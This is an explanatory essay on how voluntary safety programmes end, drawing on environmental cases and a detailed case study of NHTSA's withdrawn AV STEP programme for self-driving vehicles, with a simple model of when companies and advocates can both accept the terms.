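# Voluntary AI safety programmes: when they become law and when they lose support on both sides

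## What a voluntary safety programme is and how it can end

A voluntary programme is a set of safety obligations that companies may accept or decline without breaking the law. A binding rule is an obligation in a statute or regulation that a public authority or a court can enforce. Governments have used voluntary programmes against pollution since the mid-1980s. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) cites counts of perhaps 200 in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. Most of the evidence on how voluntary programmes fare comes from these environmental programmes. AI developers have more recently made safety commitments of the same general form, and largely the same terms apply to them.

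### Three kinds of programme

Researchers usually sort voluntary programmes by who writes the terms.

In an industry pledge, companies or their trade association write the terms themselves. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US chemical manufacturers' association adopted Responsible Care, a code of health, safety and environmental practice, and required every member to follow it. The economist Thomas Lyon describes this history in Regulation's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) and counts preventing government intervention among the code's main aims. A frontier AI framework, a developer's written account of how it finds and limits severe risks from its most capable models, is also an industry pledge as long as no law requires it.

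In a negotiated agreement, a government and an industry settle the terms together, usually a target and a timetable. From 1996, for example, Denmark's energy agency refunded almost all of the green taxes paid by energy-intensive companies that signed an agreement on energy efficiency. The AI accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026 is closest to this kind of programme. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

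In a government programme, a public agency writes the terms and companies apply to join. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran one called Performance Track, which gave public recognition and lighter inspection to facilities that committed to do more than the law required.

These types overlap, since almost every programme involves some talk between officials and companies. The mix also differs by country. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2004), in *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.*, found more than 50 federal initiatives but only two negotiated agreements among them, whereas such agreements were common in Europe. They attribute the difference to more adversarial relations between government and business, the cost of negotiating, and doubt over whether US agencies could lawfully exempt companies from existing rules. American trade associations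 also worry about antitrust law, so their pledges tend to set qualitative goals rather than prescribe specific actions.

### The parts of a programme

Every programme has obligations, the things a participant promises to do. In its 33/50 programme, the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. Such a promise needs a baseline, the level of harm or safety effort against which observers measure the results. The EPA used 1988, about three years before the programme began, so companies could count cuts they had already made.

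Participants are the companies that join a programme, and they are often few. At its peak in 2008, Performance Track had about 575 member facilities out of a potential pool of hundreds of thousands. Companies outside a programme can still benefit from it if the members' good conduct calms public anger at the whole industry. A company that benefits from others' participation without meeting the obligations itself is a free rider, whether it never joined or joined and then did little.

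A company joins for the participation benefit, meaning whatever it gains by joining, such as an exemption, faster approval or a better reputation. Under the EPA's Project XL, for example, a company that could show superior environmental results by its own methods obtained relief from particular regulations. The company weighs this benefit against the participation burden, which is everything joining requires beyond the safety work itself, such as reporting, disclosure and outside assessment. Intel's Project XL agreement took 17 months and more than 100 official meetings, and it cost the company and the government a combined $588,000. Coglianese and Nash describe a "participation paradox", in which the programmes with the largest benefits attract the fewest companies because governments set demanding entry requirements for them.

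Checks establish whether participants keep their promises. Mexico's Clean Industry programme required each company to hire an outside auditor to look for breaches of environmental law before the government would issue a certificate. An outside body that examines a participant's safety claims in this way is called an independent assessor. A programme without checks is prone to adverse selection, the tendency to attract companies that want its reputation but not its obligations. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Adverse selection could explain this result, but so could companies joining in good faith and then making less effort because nobody was checking.

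Sanctions are the penalties a participant faces for not meeting its commitments. A Danish company that did not follow through on its energy agreement had to repay its tax rebate in full. American programmes rarely have such strong sanctions. Brouhle and colleagues note that an agency can typically only revoke a company's membership.

The last part, a regulatory threat, lies outside the programme's own text. It is the chance, as companies see it, that a binding rule will come if the voluntary programme fails. Before the EPA launched 33/50, it had announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals under the Clean Air Act, and companies knew it. The best broad evidence that threats matter comes from *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), in which the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British conservation charity, scored 161 voluntary schemes. Of the schemes that ran alongside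 other policies or under a credible threat of regulation, 34 per cent scored medium or high on every measure the charity could assess, compared with 8 per cent of the others. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the threat, because a government that makes credible threats probably also designs and supervises its schemes with more care.

### Why governments choose the tool

When a hazard is new, the tests and thresholds that a regulation would cite may not exist. A voluntary programme lets an agency see what companies can do before it sets a standard. The RSPB is generally sceptical of voluntary schemes but accepts them as an interim measure for piloting new approaches. It does not accept them for serious risks that are irreversible or poorly understood, but those are often the hazards that lack standards.

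In other cases the agency knows what it wants but lacks the legal authority or political backing to demand it. President Clinton's administration proposed taxes on energy in early 1993, met fierce resistance, and had dropped the idea by June. Its climate plan later that year relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes instead. Lyon and John Maxwell treat this as the general pattern in the United States. Their *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* (2007) describes government programmes as modest subsidies that officials use when opposition rules out anything stronger.

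The other attraction is speed, because an agency can often create a voluntary programme by administrative action without waiting for a legislature. This advantage shrinks when the agency has to negotiate terms with each company. Agreements under Project XL, for example, took more than 20 months on average.

Lyon observes that industry pledges tend to arise under a strong regulatory threat, while US government programmes tend to arise where there is none. The 33/50 programme was an exception. If threats are what make companies perform, agencies tend to use voluntary programmes where companies are under the least pressure to perform.

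### Why companies and advocates distrust it

Companies have several standing complaints about voluntary programmes. Some managers regard them as paperwork, and even members of Performance Track rated its rewards as quite small when surveyed. Companies that do the work share the reputational gain with free riders, and Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often bears the cost when self-regulation fails. Another worry is that a company that meets a target cheaply shows regulators that a binding rule would be affordable, and its rivals may then have to follow that rule.

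Advocates suspect that a voluntary programme exists to prevent a law, and economists take that suspicion seriously. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models a contest in which the public must spend resources to organise for regulation. Companies can deter that effort by improving just enough that the remaining gain from a law is no longer worth the resources needed to fight for one. Lyon concludes that the public is unlikely to be worse off, because activists keep their resources and can still press for a law if the improvement disappoints them.

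That reassurance depends on the option staying open. Lyon himself doubts that it holds for government programmes. An industry that expects a friendly voluntary programme if a bill fails has more reason to spend money on defeating the bill. Companies may also invest in equipment that suits the voluntary target, which would make a stricter rule more expensive later.

Advocates also object to how officials and companies negotiate the terms. *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, a set of briefs by Barth, Brau and colleagues from a European research network, repeatedly raises the problem of closed-door negotiation, which excludes third parties and leaves regulators open to capture by the industry they oversee. Opening the process would help, but it would take time and money and reduce the flexibility that is largely why companies value voluntary programmes.

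### Four endings

A voluntary safety programme can become law, continue and have an effect, continue without having one, or be abandoned. "Ending" here means the programme's condition when it is assessed, because one that has had no effect for years may still become law.

A voluntary programme has been **absorbed into law** when a statute or regulation takes over its obligations and applies them to companies that never joined. In 1988 the chemical company DuPont volunteered to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer, by 1999. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, then required only a 50 per cent cut by that date. By June 1990 governments had amended it to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. Many observers credited DuPont's pledge with prompting the tighter standard, which benefited DuPont because it led the market in substitutes.

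Without a link of that sort, the fact that a law came after a programme is weak evidence that the programme led to it. Binding limits on many of the 33/50 chemicals followed the voluntary programme, but the EPA had planned them beforehand. Anyone judging a programme should therefore compare its text with the law's and look for signs that lawmakers drew on the participants' experience. Absorption into federal law can also weaken protection in states that had stricter rules, if the federal law preempts (overrides) state or local law.

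**Lasting with effect.** The programme continues, and participants do better than they would have done without it. Improvement among members does not establish this, because companies that were already improving are the most likely to join. Evaluators need a credible baseline and, where possible, a comparison with similar companies that stayed out. *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, a Resources magazine article on case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, reports effects between zero and 28 per cent, with energy programmes typically near 5 per cent. The Danish agreements cut energy use by between 2 and 8 per cent, though the higher figure is based on a small number of companies.

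Comparing participants with outsiders can also make a programme look less effective than it is. Lyon and Maxwell warn that participants and non-participants may perform alike after the early phase of even a successful government programme. Useful techniques can spread to companies that never joined, and in that case similar performance is a sign of success.

A programme can **last without effect**, keeping its members and publicity while its results match what would have happened anyway. German industry pledged in 1995 to cut fuel consumption by up to 20 per cent from 1987 levels by 2005, and had met most of its commitments by 2000. Cement was the only industry with a long enough record to test, and its fuel efficiency improved at about the same rate under the pledge as over the previous two decades.

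This ending seems to be common. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, a 2003 report by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, called the environmental effectiveness of such programmes "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low". The RSPB, a charity that campaigns for environmental regulation, found that 82 per cent of the schemes it reviewed did poorly on at least one of three measures: how ambitious the targets were, whether participants met them, and how many companies took part. It had data on all three for fewer than a fifth of the schemes, but missing data would tend to hide poor scores, so the true share may be higher.

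Separately, voluntary programmes often lack evidence of whether they worked. Coglianese's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* points out that the EPA never collected data on trends among facilities outside Performance Track, so it could not show whether the programme had caused any improvement.

An official notice or a closed application process shows that a programme has been **abandoned**, but the reason is harder to establish. The EPA ended its 33/50 programme in 1996 after declaring that releases had fallen by half. It renamed Climate Wise, a programme on industrial greenhouse gases, and moved it under its Energy Star label. Both cases differ from a programme that closes because nobody will defend it.

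### Losing both sides

A programme loses support on both sides when companies would rather stay out and advocates would rather see it replaced or ended. Complaints from both sides do not show that a programme is failing, because in a workable compromise each side would have preferred other terms but still prefers the programme to what it would get without one. A Danish company, for example, might have resented both the tax and the energy audit but signed because the rebate was worth more than the trouble.

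How a voluntary programme ends depends on the range of safety levels that are both high enough for advocates and cheap enough for companies. That range may be empty. A stronger threat of regulation does not always widen it, because the threat makes companies more willing to join but also gives advocates a reason to hold out for the law. A heavy participation burden narrows the range by lowering the safety level companies will accept. Advocates will accept a lower level in return only if they value the reporting or assessment involved.

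Project XL had this problem. Companies complained about how long negotiations took, advocacy groups feared that exemptions would let polluters off lightly, and the EPA stopped taking proposals in 2003. Comments were similarly split on the US government's proposed programme for automated vehicles, which it withdrew in June 2026. The main carmakers' association warned that reporting burdens would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme made mandatory, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

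Each side's actions are better evidence of its support than its statements. Under a compromise, companies complain but still sign, and advocates who criticise the terms still oppose repeal. When a programme has lost the support of both sides, companies stop applying and no one outside the agency argues for keeping it.

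## A worked case: the US automated-vehicle programme withdrawn in 2026

In January 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for self-driving vehicles. It withdrew the proposal in June 2026, so no company joined. AV STEP stood for the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program. An ADS, or automated driving system, does all of the driving, at least in some conditions, without an attentive human driver.

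AV STEP is useful evidence on how a programme loses support on both sides, because NHTSA set out the terms in a long proposal and companies, unions and safety groups explained in writing what they disliked about them. It cannot show whether outside assessment or reporting makes vehicles safer, because the programme never opened.

### Voluntary disclosure and the 2021 crash order

US law requires little advance review of self-driving vehicles. A manufacturer certifies its own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and windscreens, and can then sell them or run them on public roads. None of those standards sets a performance requirement for an automated driving system. A company can therefore add such a system to an ordinary car without asking NHTSA, as long as it obeys state and local law. NHTSA can make a manufacturer recall a system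 with a dangerous defect, but by then the vehicles are usually on the road.

NHTSA first tried asking companies for information. Its 2016 policy on automated vehicles invited developers to tell the agency how they handled safety, and guidance in 2017 encouraged them to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment", which NHTSA posts online. Some of these assessments were informative. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, explained in 2022 that its safety argument still relied partly on how it hired and trained the operators in the cab, and that those claims would no longer apply once it removed the operators.

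The agency later added AV TEST, an online database where developers and public agencies could post information about road tests. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truck drivers, asked NHTSA to require submissions. NHTSA refused because it considered the change outside the initiative's scope, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA rejects call to make AV test reporting mandatory*.

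These efforts left large gaps. In its AV STEP proposal, *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), NHTSA said there was little public information even on how many self-driving vehicles were operating and where. Much of what the public did know came from the companies promoting the technology.

NHTSA got more from a mandatory reporting order than from its voluntary programmes. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the automated system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. By January 2025 the order had produced hundreds of reports on self-driving vehicles, and NHTSA followed up on many of them. NHTSA could also enforce the order, and in September 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to a consent order over its crash reporting.

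But crash reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and NHTSA cannot calculate crash rates from them without figures for miles driven. The agency hoped to use AV STEP to learn about a system's design and operation earlier, from companies that were not legally required to share this information.

### Who could join

NHTSA's chief counsel signed the pre-publication version of the proposal on 19 December 2024. The Federal Register published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump's second term began, and NHTSA took comments until 17 March.

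NHTSA limited membership to vehicle manufacturers, developers of driving systems, fleet operators, and companies that integrate a driving system into a vehicle. At least one such company had to keep operational control of the vehicles, which broadly meant running them as a fleet. This excluded privately owned self-driving cars. NHTSA wanted to deal directly with companies that understood the vehicles and could collect data from them and take them out of service.

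The programme had two steps. Step 1 was for vehicles that always ran with a trained safety operator, on board or remote, who watched continuously and could take control. Step 2 was for vehicles that ran without one. A company could apply directly for Step 2, and a company with several systems could enter them at different steps. NHTSA expected more mature technology at Step 2, and Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025) predicted closer scrutiny of those applications.

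Participants could not carry members of the public in vehicles that relied on a safety operator, because NHTSA thought such systems were not ready for passengers. It also proposed to forbid most remote driving, with exceptions for short manoeuvres such as moving a stopped vehicle out of a traffic lane.

Each participant would have received a letter with its own conditions, including the vehicles, places and uses NHTSA had approved and the maximum fleet size. The agency could have raised that maximum as a system matured or lowered it when problems appeared.

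### The application and the independent assessor

An applicant had to describe its operation, down to the make, model and position of every sensor. It had to explain how its vehicles would identify and obey traffic laws, including any conditions in which the design might let a vehicle break one. NHTSA also asked what a vehicle would do when it could not continue safely, and who would respond.

The most demanding requirement was an outside review of the applicant's safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases. NHTSA chose this approach because no available test could establish that an automated driving system was safe, so the agency would instead judge how carefully a company had reasoned about risk.

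The independent assessor would check whether the evidence supported the company's claims, for example whether the company had identified the hazards its vehicles might meet and whether its simulation tools were accurate. At Step 1 the assessor could accept that a safety operator would catch what the system missed, but at Step 2 the system had to handle every situation within its operating conditions on its own. The assessor also had to examine the company's management, including whether pressure to hit development milestones discouraged staff from reporting safety concerns.

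The review also covered industry standards. Because the existing standards overlapped and sometimes conflicted, NHTSA left the assessor to decide which were relevant. The assessor would then say how far the company met each one and judge any reasons the company gave for departing from them.

To protect independence, NHTSA would have rejected an assessment if an interested company owned the assessor, if the assessor had a financial stake in such a company, or if the fee depended on the result. An assessor that had helped to develop the product could still have done the work but would have had to disclose the connection. The applicant would also have had to disclose any other assessment it had started on the same subjects, so that NHTSA could see whether it had replaced an unfavourable reviewer with a more favourable one.

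NHTSA was much vaguer about assessors' competence. It asked for "suitable" education, experience and accreditations, without naming an accrediting body or approving any firms. A favourable report would not guarantee admission. Agency staff would also question the applicant, meet the assessor and send the company a draft decision, which would normally become final after ten business days. NHTSA set no comparable timetable for the questioning, which was likely to take the longest.

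### Reports, publicity and removal

Participants would have reported quarterly on the number of vehicles in use and the miles driven under automated control, broken down by zip code and hour of the day. The reports would also have had to cover vehicles that needed rescuing, minor contacts with people or objects, harsh acceleration and braking, and unplanned interruptions to the driving system. Companies at Step 1 would have reported how well their safety operators performed. Those at Step 2 would have proposed their own measures of safe driving, because developers had not settled on common ones.

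NHTSA wanted a separate report of every crash involving a participating vehicle, even if the automated system was off, and video of the most serious crashes. Companies also had to report traffic violations they knew about, whether or not the police had issued a ticket.

To make a significant change to its operation, a company had to give at least seven days' notice and get an assessor's opinion on whether the change undermined the earlier review. If it did, the company had to wait for NHTSA's written approval. This rule addressed the problem that developers keep changing the software after an assessor has finished.

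NHTSA planned to publish much of this information: who had applied, where the vehicles would run, how many there were, whether they would carry passengers and how far each review had progressed. A company that wanted to keep those facts confidential could not take part.

If a problem arose, NHTSA could narrow the conditions in a participant's letter, suspend the operation or expel the company. A change would normally take effect after ten business days, or immediately in a severe case. Expulsion would be a weaker sanction for a company whose vehicles already met federal standards than for one that needed a federal exemption, which it would lose on leaving the programme. The company with compliant vehicles could leave and keep driving them, although NHTSA could still order a recall.

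### What companies would have gained

For a company whose vehicles met federal standards, the benefit of joining was mostly reputation. NHTSA suggested that membership might reassure the public, insurers, business partners and state officials, and that companies might join because their competitors had. But it also insisted that acceptance into the programme was no assurance of safety, and the more clearly it said this, the less public trust a company could gain by joining.

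Participants also still had to comply with state and local laws, including permit requirements, because NHTSA chose not to preempt those laws. The agency offered only to look for overlaps in reporting.

Exemptions were the more substantial reward. Some developers build vehicles without steering wheels, pedals or mirrors, which can violate federal standards written for human drivers. AV STEP would have given these developers a new way to obtain an exemption. It would also have given them a way to install an automated system in a compliant vehicle even if that disabled equipment the standards require.

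NHTSA intended this route to sit between two that already existed.

| Exemption route | Vehicles it suited | Main constraint | Use for self-driving vehicles when NHTSA proposed AV STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, from 2018 | Prototypes in small numbers | Imported vehicles only; NHTSA often checked each route turn by turn | 293 vehicles in 249 projects from 2016 to 2023, counting requests before the programme had its name |
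| General exemption | Mature vehicles, including those for sale | The company had to meet a legal test, such as overall safety equal to that of a compliant vehicle | Fewer than five requests, one granted |
| AV STEP exemption | Larger fleets late in development | Independent assessment, regular reports and continued control of the vehicles | Proposed only |

Under the 2018 programme, a company might have to ask permission to add a single stop to a route, which is unworkable for a large fleet. Only one self-driving vehicle had received a general exemption. AV STEP's appeal to developers of unconventional vehicles therefore depended on these older options staying narrow and slow, and NHTSA had the power to change both.

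### Where the objections conflicted

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, welcomed the AV STEP proposal in December 2024. In its formal comment three months later, it still supported the aim of a national programme but was much less enthusiastic about this one, doubting that it was worth the reporting burden (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2025). Unions and safety groups objected for opposing reasons, and on several points NHTSA could not have satisfied one side without making the programme worse for the other.

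**Reporting.** The Alliance called the quarterly reports "quite burdensome". It asked NHTSA to drop crash reports for vehicles with the automated system switched off, and argued that tracking every zip code made little sense for a system that could run on any American highway. It also feared that companies would have to report every instance of speeding, ticketed or not, within days. The Transportation Trades Department, a group of 37 transport unions, thought the reporting rules were too flexible and asked for stricter ones in *NHTSA's Proposed Rule for AV Step Raises Serious Safety Concerns* (2025). It also criticised NHTSA for being willing to adapt its requirements to reports that companies already gave the states.

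The two sides wanted the data for different purposes. The Alliance thought NHTSA should collect only what it needed to write a future standard, which might take a limited set of well-defined measurements. The unions wanted reports that would let the agency supervise vehicles already in traffic, and a shorter list could have been inadequate for that.

**State law.** The Alliance wanted participants to be exempt from state rules on vehicle design, construction and performance, while states kept control of matters such as traffic law and registration. That could have made membership far more valuable. But other commenters defended state-by-state oversight, and the programme had no federal performance standard to replace the state rules.

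The unions praised the requirement that companies keep operational control of the vehicles, because it made clear who was liable for failures, and urged NHTSA to enforce it. The Alliance objected that the requirement shut out most cars with "Level 3" systems, which drive themselves in limited conditions and hand control back to a human driver when those conditions end. Manufacturers sell these cars to private owners and do not run them as fleets.

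**Voluntary status.** The union group and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a lobbying coalition, asked for mandatory federal standards. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, preferred to make the programme itself compulsory. It argued that unproven technology should not operate on public roads in unpredictable conditions.

Both sides of this last disagreement accepted NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for a performance standard did not yet exist. NHTSA therefore wanted a voluntary programme to gather the missing evidence, but the unions objected that without a standard, companies would be choosing their own measures of safety while the public shared the road with their vehicles.

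The unions' argument is stronger against exemptions than against the rest of AV STEP. Refusing an exemption keeps a vehicle that doesn't meet federal standards off the road, but companies were already running compliant vehicles without NHTSA's approval and could continue without the programme. For those vehicles, the immediate effect of not creating AV STEP was less information. The unions could still reasonably prefer that outcome if they expected official membership to reassure the public and weaken the case for binding rules, and they did warn that acceptance would look like an endorsement.

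The Alliance also wanted a binding federal standard eventually, but one under which manufacturers would certify their own vehicles, as they do for brakes, and which would override differing state rules. Both sides asked for federal standards, but that did not mean they agreed on what should replace AV STEP.

### Objections a redesign could have met

Both sides questioned whether the independent assessor would be competent. The Alliance asked what would make an assessor acceptable and doubted that outside bodies were able to do the work. The unions feared that a company could hire any "somewhat qualified individual" and that nobody would hold the assessor to account. They pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the doctors who examine certain aviation workers and can strike off those who wrongly clear someone.

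NHTSA could have published qualification criteria, kept a list of approved assessors and removed any that did poor work. That would have made clear who counted as qualified and given the unions much of the accountability they sought. It would not have won the Alliance over completely, because the Alliance preferred to let manufacturers certify their own safety cases.

The ban on passengers in supervised vehicles looks easier to fix. The Alliance pointed out that the ban might push companies to remove safety staff sooner so that they could carry the public. Staff can also help passengers or deal with a breakdown. The unions wanted trained people on public transport, so they had little reason to oppose a change that kept staff on board, although they would probably have asked for training requirements.

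NHTSA could also have accepted several of the Alliance's smaller requests with little loss of safety. The Alliance asked for deadlines for the agency's replies, a standard report format, and some comparison with human drivers when NHTSA published data. The public could misread a raw count of interruptions or minor contacts, particularly if a cautious company recorded more of them than a careless one.

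NHTSA had described how it would restrict, suspend or expel participants in AV STEP, so the unions overstated the problem when they said the programme had no specific enforcement mechanisms. But expulsion was a weak penalty for a company with compliant vehicles, and the proposal included no comparable sanction for assessors. Clearer penalties would have helped gain the unions' support and would also have given companies slightly more reason to stay out.

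These changes would have improved AV STEP, but they probably would not have attracted enough companies to fill it. Few of the changes reduced the reporting that the Alliance considered most burdensome, and none gave companies with compliant vehicles a stronger reason to join.

### Why NHTSA gave up

NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. In its summary of the decision, the agency cited a re-evaluation of the proposal, the comments, and progress on its other automated-vehicle work. The law firm Crowell & Moring gives a fuller account of the notice, though it misdates the original proposal to January 2026. According to the firm, NHTSA had wanted a programme that would let it oversee a "substantial volume" of self-driving operations, and concluded from industry's comments that participation would be "minimal". The agency also cited the disputes over state law and the assessor.

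The prediction of low participation was plausible. The ACES Mobility Coalition, another industry group, objected to unnecessary reporting and new restrictions with no meaningful benefit. But comments are an imperfect guide to who will join, because a company that wants easier terms has a reason to say it will stay away. The Alliance was warning about the reporting requirements as drafted, and it also proposed amendments and pointed to a less stringent alternative that NHTSA had described. Low expected participation was therefore at least as much a reason to revise the proposal as to drop it.

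Changes to the exemptions explain more. NHTSA expanded the Automated Vehicle Exemption Program in April 2025, a month after the comment period closed, and opened it to vehicles built in the United States. In June 2025 it announced a faster process for general exemptions. Companies could now hope for much of AV STEP's main reward without its quarterly reports or compulsory outside assessor. NHTSA had been making the alternatives more attractive for more than a year when it counted low participation against the programme.

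NHTSA presented these changes as other ways of reaching AV STEP's goals, such as removing unnecessary barriers. They serve that goal but do much less for transparency, which was part of the programme's name. The agency also listed a slimmed-down version of the 2021 crash-reporting order among its achievements, and described the cuts as removing duplicate requirements.

The change of administration probably also mattered. NHTSA's new leaders had inherited a proposal that their predecessors published in their last week in office, and their own framework for automated vehicles put more weight on removing regulatory barriers. It is hard to tell how much the comments persuaded them and how much they supplied reasons for a decision the leaders already favoured. Either way, neither companies nor safety groups gave them much reason to keep the programme.

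### Exemptions, standards and bills since the withdrawal

NHTSA has replaced parts of AV STEP with separate measures, moving fastest on exemptions. In July 2026 Zoox, a robotaxi developer, received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). A notice scheduled for publication at the end of that month contained interim guidance on exemptions for commercial deployment (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Sidley reports that NHTSA has also begun to grant demonstration exemptions to domestic companies, although the rule that would formally extend the exemptions to them is still in progress.

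NHTSA is updating its technical guidance for automated vehicles for the first time since 2017. The update covers some of what AV STEP's assessors would have examined, such as safety management, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, but no outsider has to check whether a company follows the guidance.

NHTSA is also rewriting existing vehicle standards so that manufacturers can certify driverless vehicles without exemptions. *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), published in March, proposed changes to the standard on transmission controls. On the day it withdrew AV STEP, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles with no manual controls, though they would still have to stop within the same distance as other vehicles. These amendments address how driverless vehicles can meet hardware rules and do not test how well they drive.

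A rule on how automated vehicles drive is at a much earlier stage. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration was working on such requirements in July 2026, in response to mishaps. NHTSA plans to seek public comment on how to assess the performance of automated driving systems, according to its regulatory agenda. The agency expects eventually to identify skills that a system must demonstrate in objective, repeatable tests, and measures that predict safety outcomes.

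AV STEP would have supplied evidence for this standard. Without the programme's quarterly mileage data and assessed safety cases, NHTSA will have to rely more on crash reports, exemption holders and its own research to develop it. NHTSA told Congress that its research programme is working on safety assessment methods, and the agency held a workshop with outside participants in November 2025. That may be enough, especially if companies seeking exemptions provide good data. But exemption holders are a selected group, and companies with compliant vehicles have no equivalent reason to share what they know.

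In September 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a national strategy for automated vehicles. Guthrie's *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built* (2026) reports the announcement along with the department's promise to move "at the speed of Trump". The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* describes the strategy as a roadmap for putting safety first, cutting red tape and encouraging innovation.

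Congress can settle the dispute over state law, which NHTSA chose to leave alone in AV STEP. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, according to the introduced text reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would create federal rules on the design, construction and performance of self-driving vehicles and encourage their testing and deployment. At the end of June 2026 it was one of many proposals before Congress, some of which would also reform the exemption process, and a bill to renew federal transport funding was a likely way to pass them. Inside Global Tech (2026), a legal blog, described the next year and a half as an uncommon opportunity for companies to shape the rules. For a carmaker with limited staff and lobbying money, trying to shape those rules was a better use of both than applying to a programme like AV STEP.

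## Estimating who will join and whether both sides can accept the terms

NHTSA learned from comments on a finished proposal how few companies wanted to join AV STEP. A designer can roughly estimate participation much earlier by comparing what a company would pay inside a programme with what it expects to pay without one. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) gave this comparison its standard form. In its model, a regulator offers a company a voluntary target, and if the two cannot agree, a legislature may impose a binding rule. The company accepts any target that costs it no more than the cost of the rule multiplied by the probability that the legislature imposes it.

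### A joining condition with numbers

The illustration here simplifies that model and adds the participation burden and the participation benefit. Let *a* be the safety effort a company would make voluntarily and *m* the effort a binding rule would demand. Suppose that the cost of effort is its square, so that each extra step costs more than the last. Let *p* be the regulatory threat, *r* the participation burden and *B* the participation benefit, with *r* and *B* in the same units as cost. The company joins if

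a² + r ≤ p·m² + B

The left side is the cost of joining. The right side is the expected cost of the rule the company hopes to avoid, plus the company's reward for joining.

Advocates care about the amount of safety effort, whatever it costs the company. If they hold out for a law, they get *m* with some chance *q* and, in this simple version, nothing otherwise. They therefore accept the programme if

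a ≥ q·m

*p* and *q* are separate because the two sides may judge the odds differently. The numbers below are invented, and *m* is 10 throughout.

| Case | p | q | r | B | Least effort advocates accept | Most effort companies accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same odds, free to join | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Heavy reporting | 0.25 | 0.25 | 20 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Heavy reporting with a reward | 0.25 | 0.25 | 20 | 16 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
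| Confident advocates | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

When joining is free and both sides see a one-in-four chance of a rule, both can accept any voluntary effort from 2.5 to 5. The rule would require an effort of 10 and cost the company 100, so its expected cost is 25, the same as the cost of a voluntary effort of 5. Advocates expect as much safety from a certain effort of 2.5 as from a one-in-four chance of an effort of 10. A range exists because the certain effort costs the company only 6.25.

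Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, prove a more general version of this result. If costs rise ever faster with effort, and the regulator values each further improvement less than the one before, some voluntary level of effort always suits both the regulator and the company. The regulator also saves the work of getting a law passed. But the model assumes that the two sides agree on the odds of a law passing, and that joining costs nothing beyond the safety work itself.

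A participation burden of 20 leaves no terms that both sides would accept, even though the safety obligations have not changed. The company would spend up to 25 to avoid the rule, but 20 of that goes on reports and assessors. The remaining 5 pays for an effort of only 2.2, and advocates want 2.5. AV STEP had a similar problem with companies whose vehicles already met federal standards.

A benefit of 16 raises the most a company will do to 4.6 and restores the range of levels that both sides can accept. The benefit doesn't have to cover the whole burden. In this example any benefit above 1.25 is enough, although a designer who is guessing at everyone's costs would want a wider margin.

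In the last case, advocates think a rule is more likely than not, so they want an effort of at least 6, while companies will accept at most 5. Nobody's costs have changed, and each side's estimate of the odds might be reasonable given what it knows. News that moves the two estimates closer, such as a bill failing in committee, could restore a range that both sides accept without any change to the programme.

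In general, some level suits both sides as long as the net burden (the burden minus the benefit) is no larger than (p − q²)·m². When both sides see the same odds of a rule, that limit is highest at odds of 0.5, where it is 25. With no net burden, the acceptable range at those odds runs from 5 to 7.1. At 0.05, the limit is just 4.75, because companies have little to fear. At 0.9, advocates want at least 9 and companies accept at most about 9.5, which leaves room for a net burden of only 9. A programme with demanding reports therefore has its best prospects when a law is a real possibility but far from certain.

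### Applying the condition to real companies

A designer has to infer *p* and *q*, because companies gain by sounding ready to walk away and advocates gain by sounding sure of a law. The public record is a better guide than either side's statements. It shows whether the agency already has the legal authority, whether it has announced a rule, and how far any bill has got. Companies also differ, so the number that join is the number that meet the condition. Those already close to the voluntary level are likely to join first, because complying would cost them the least.

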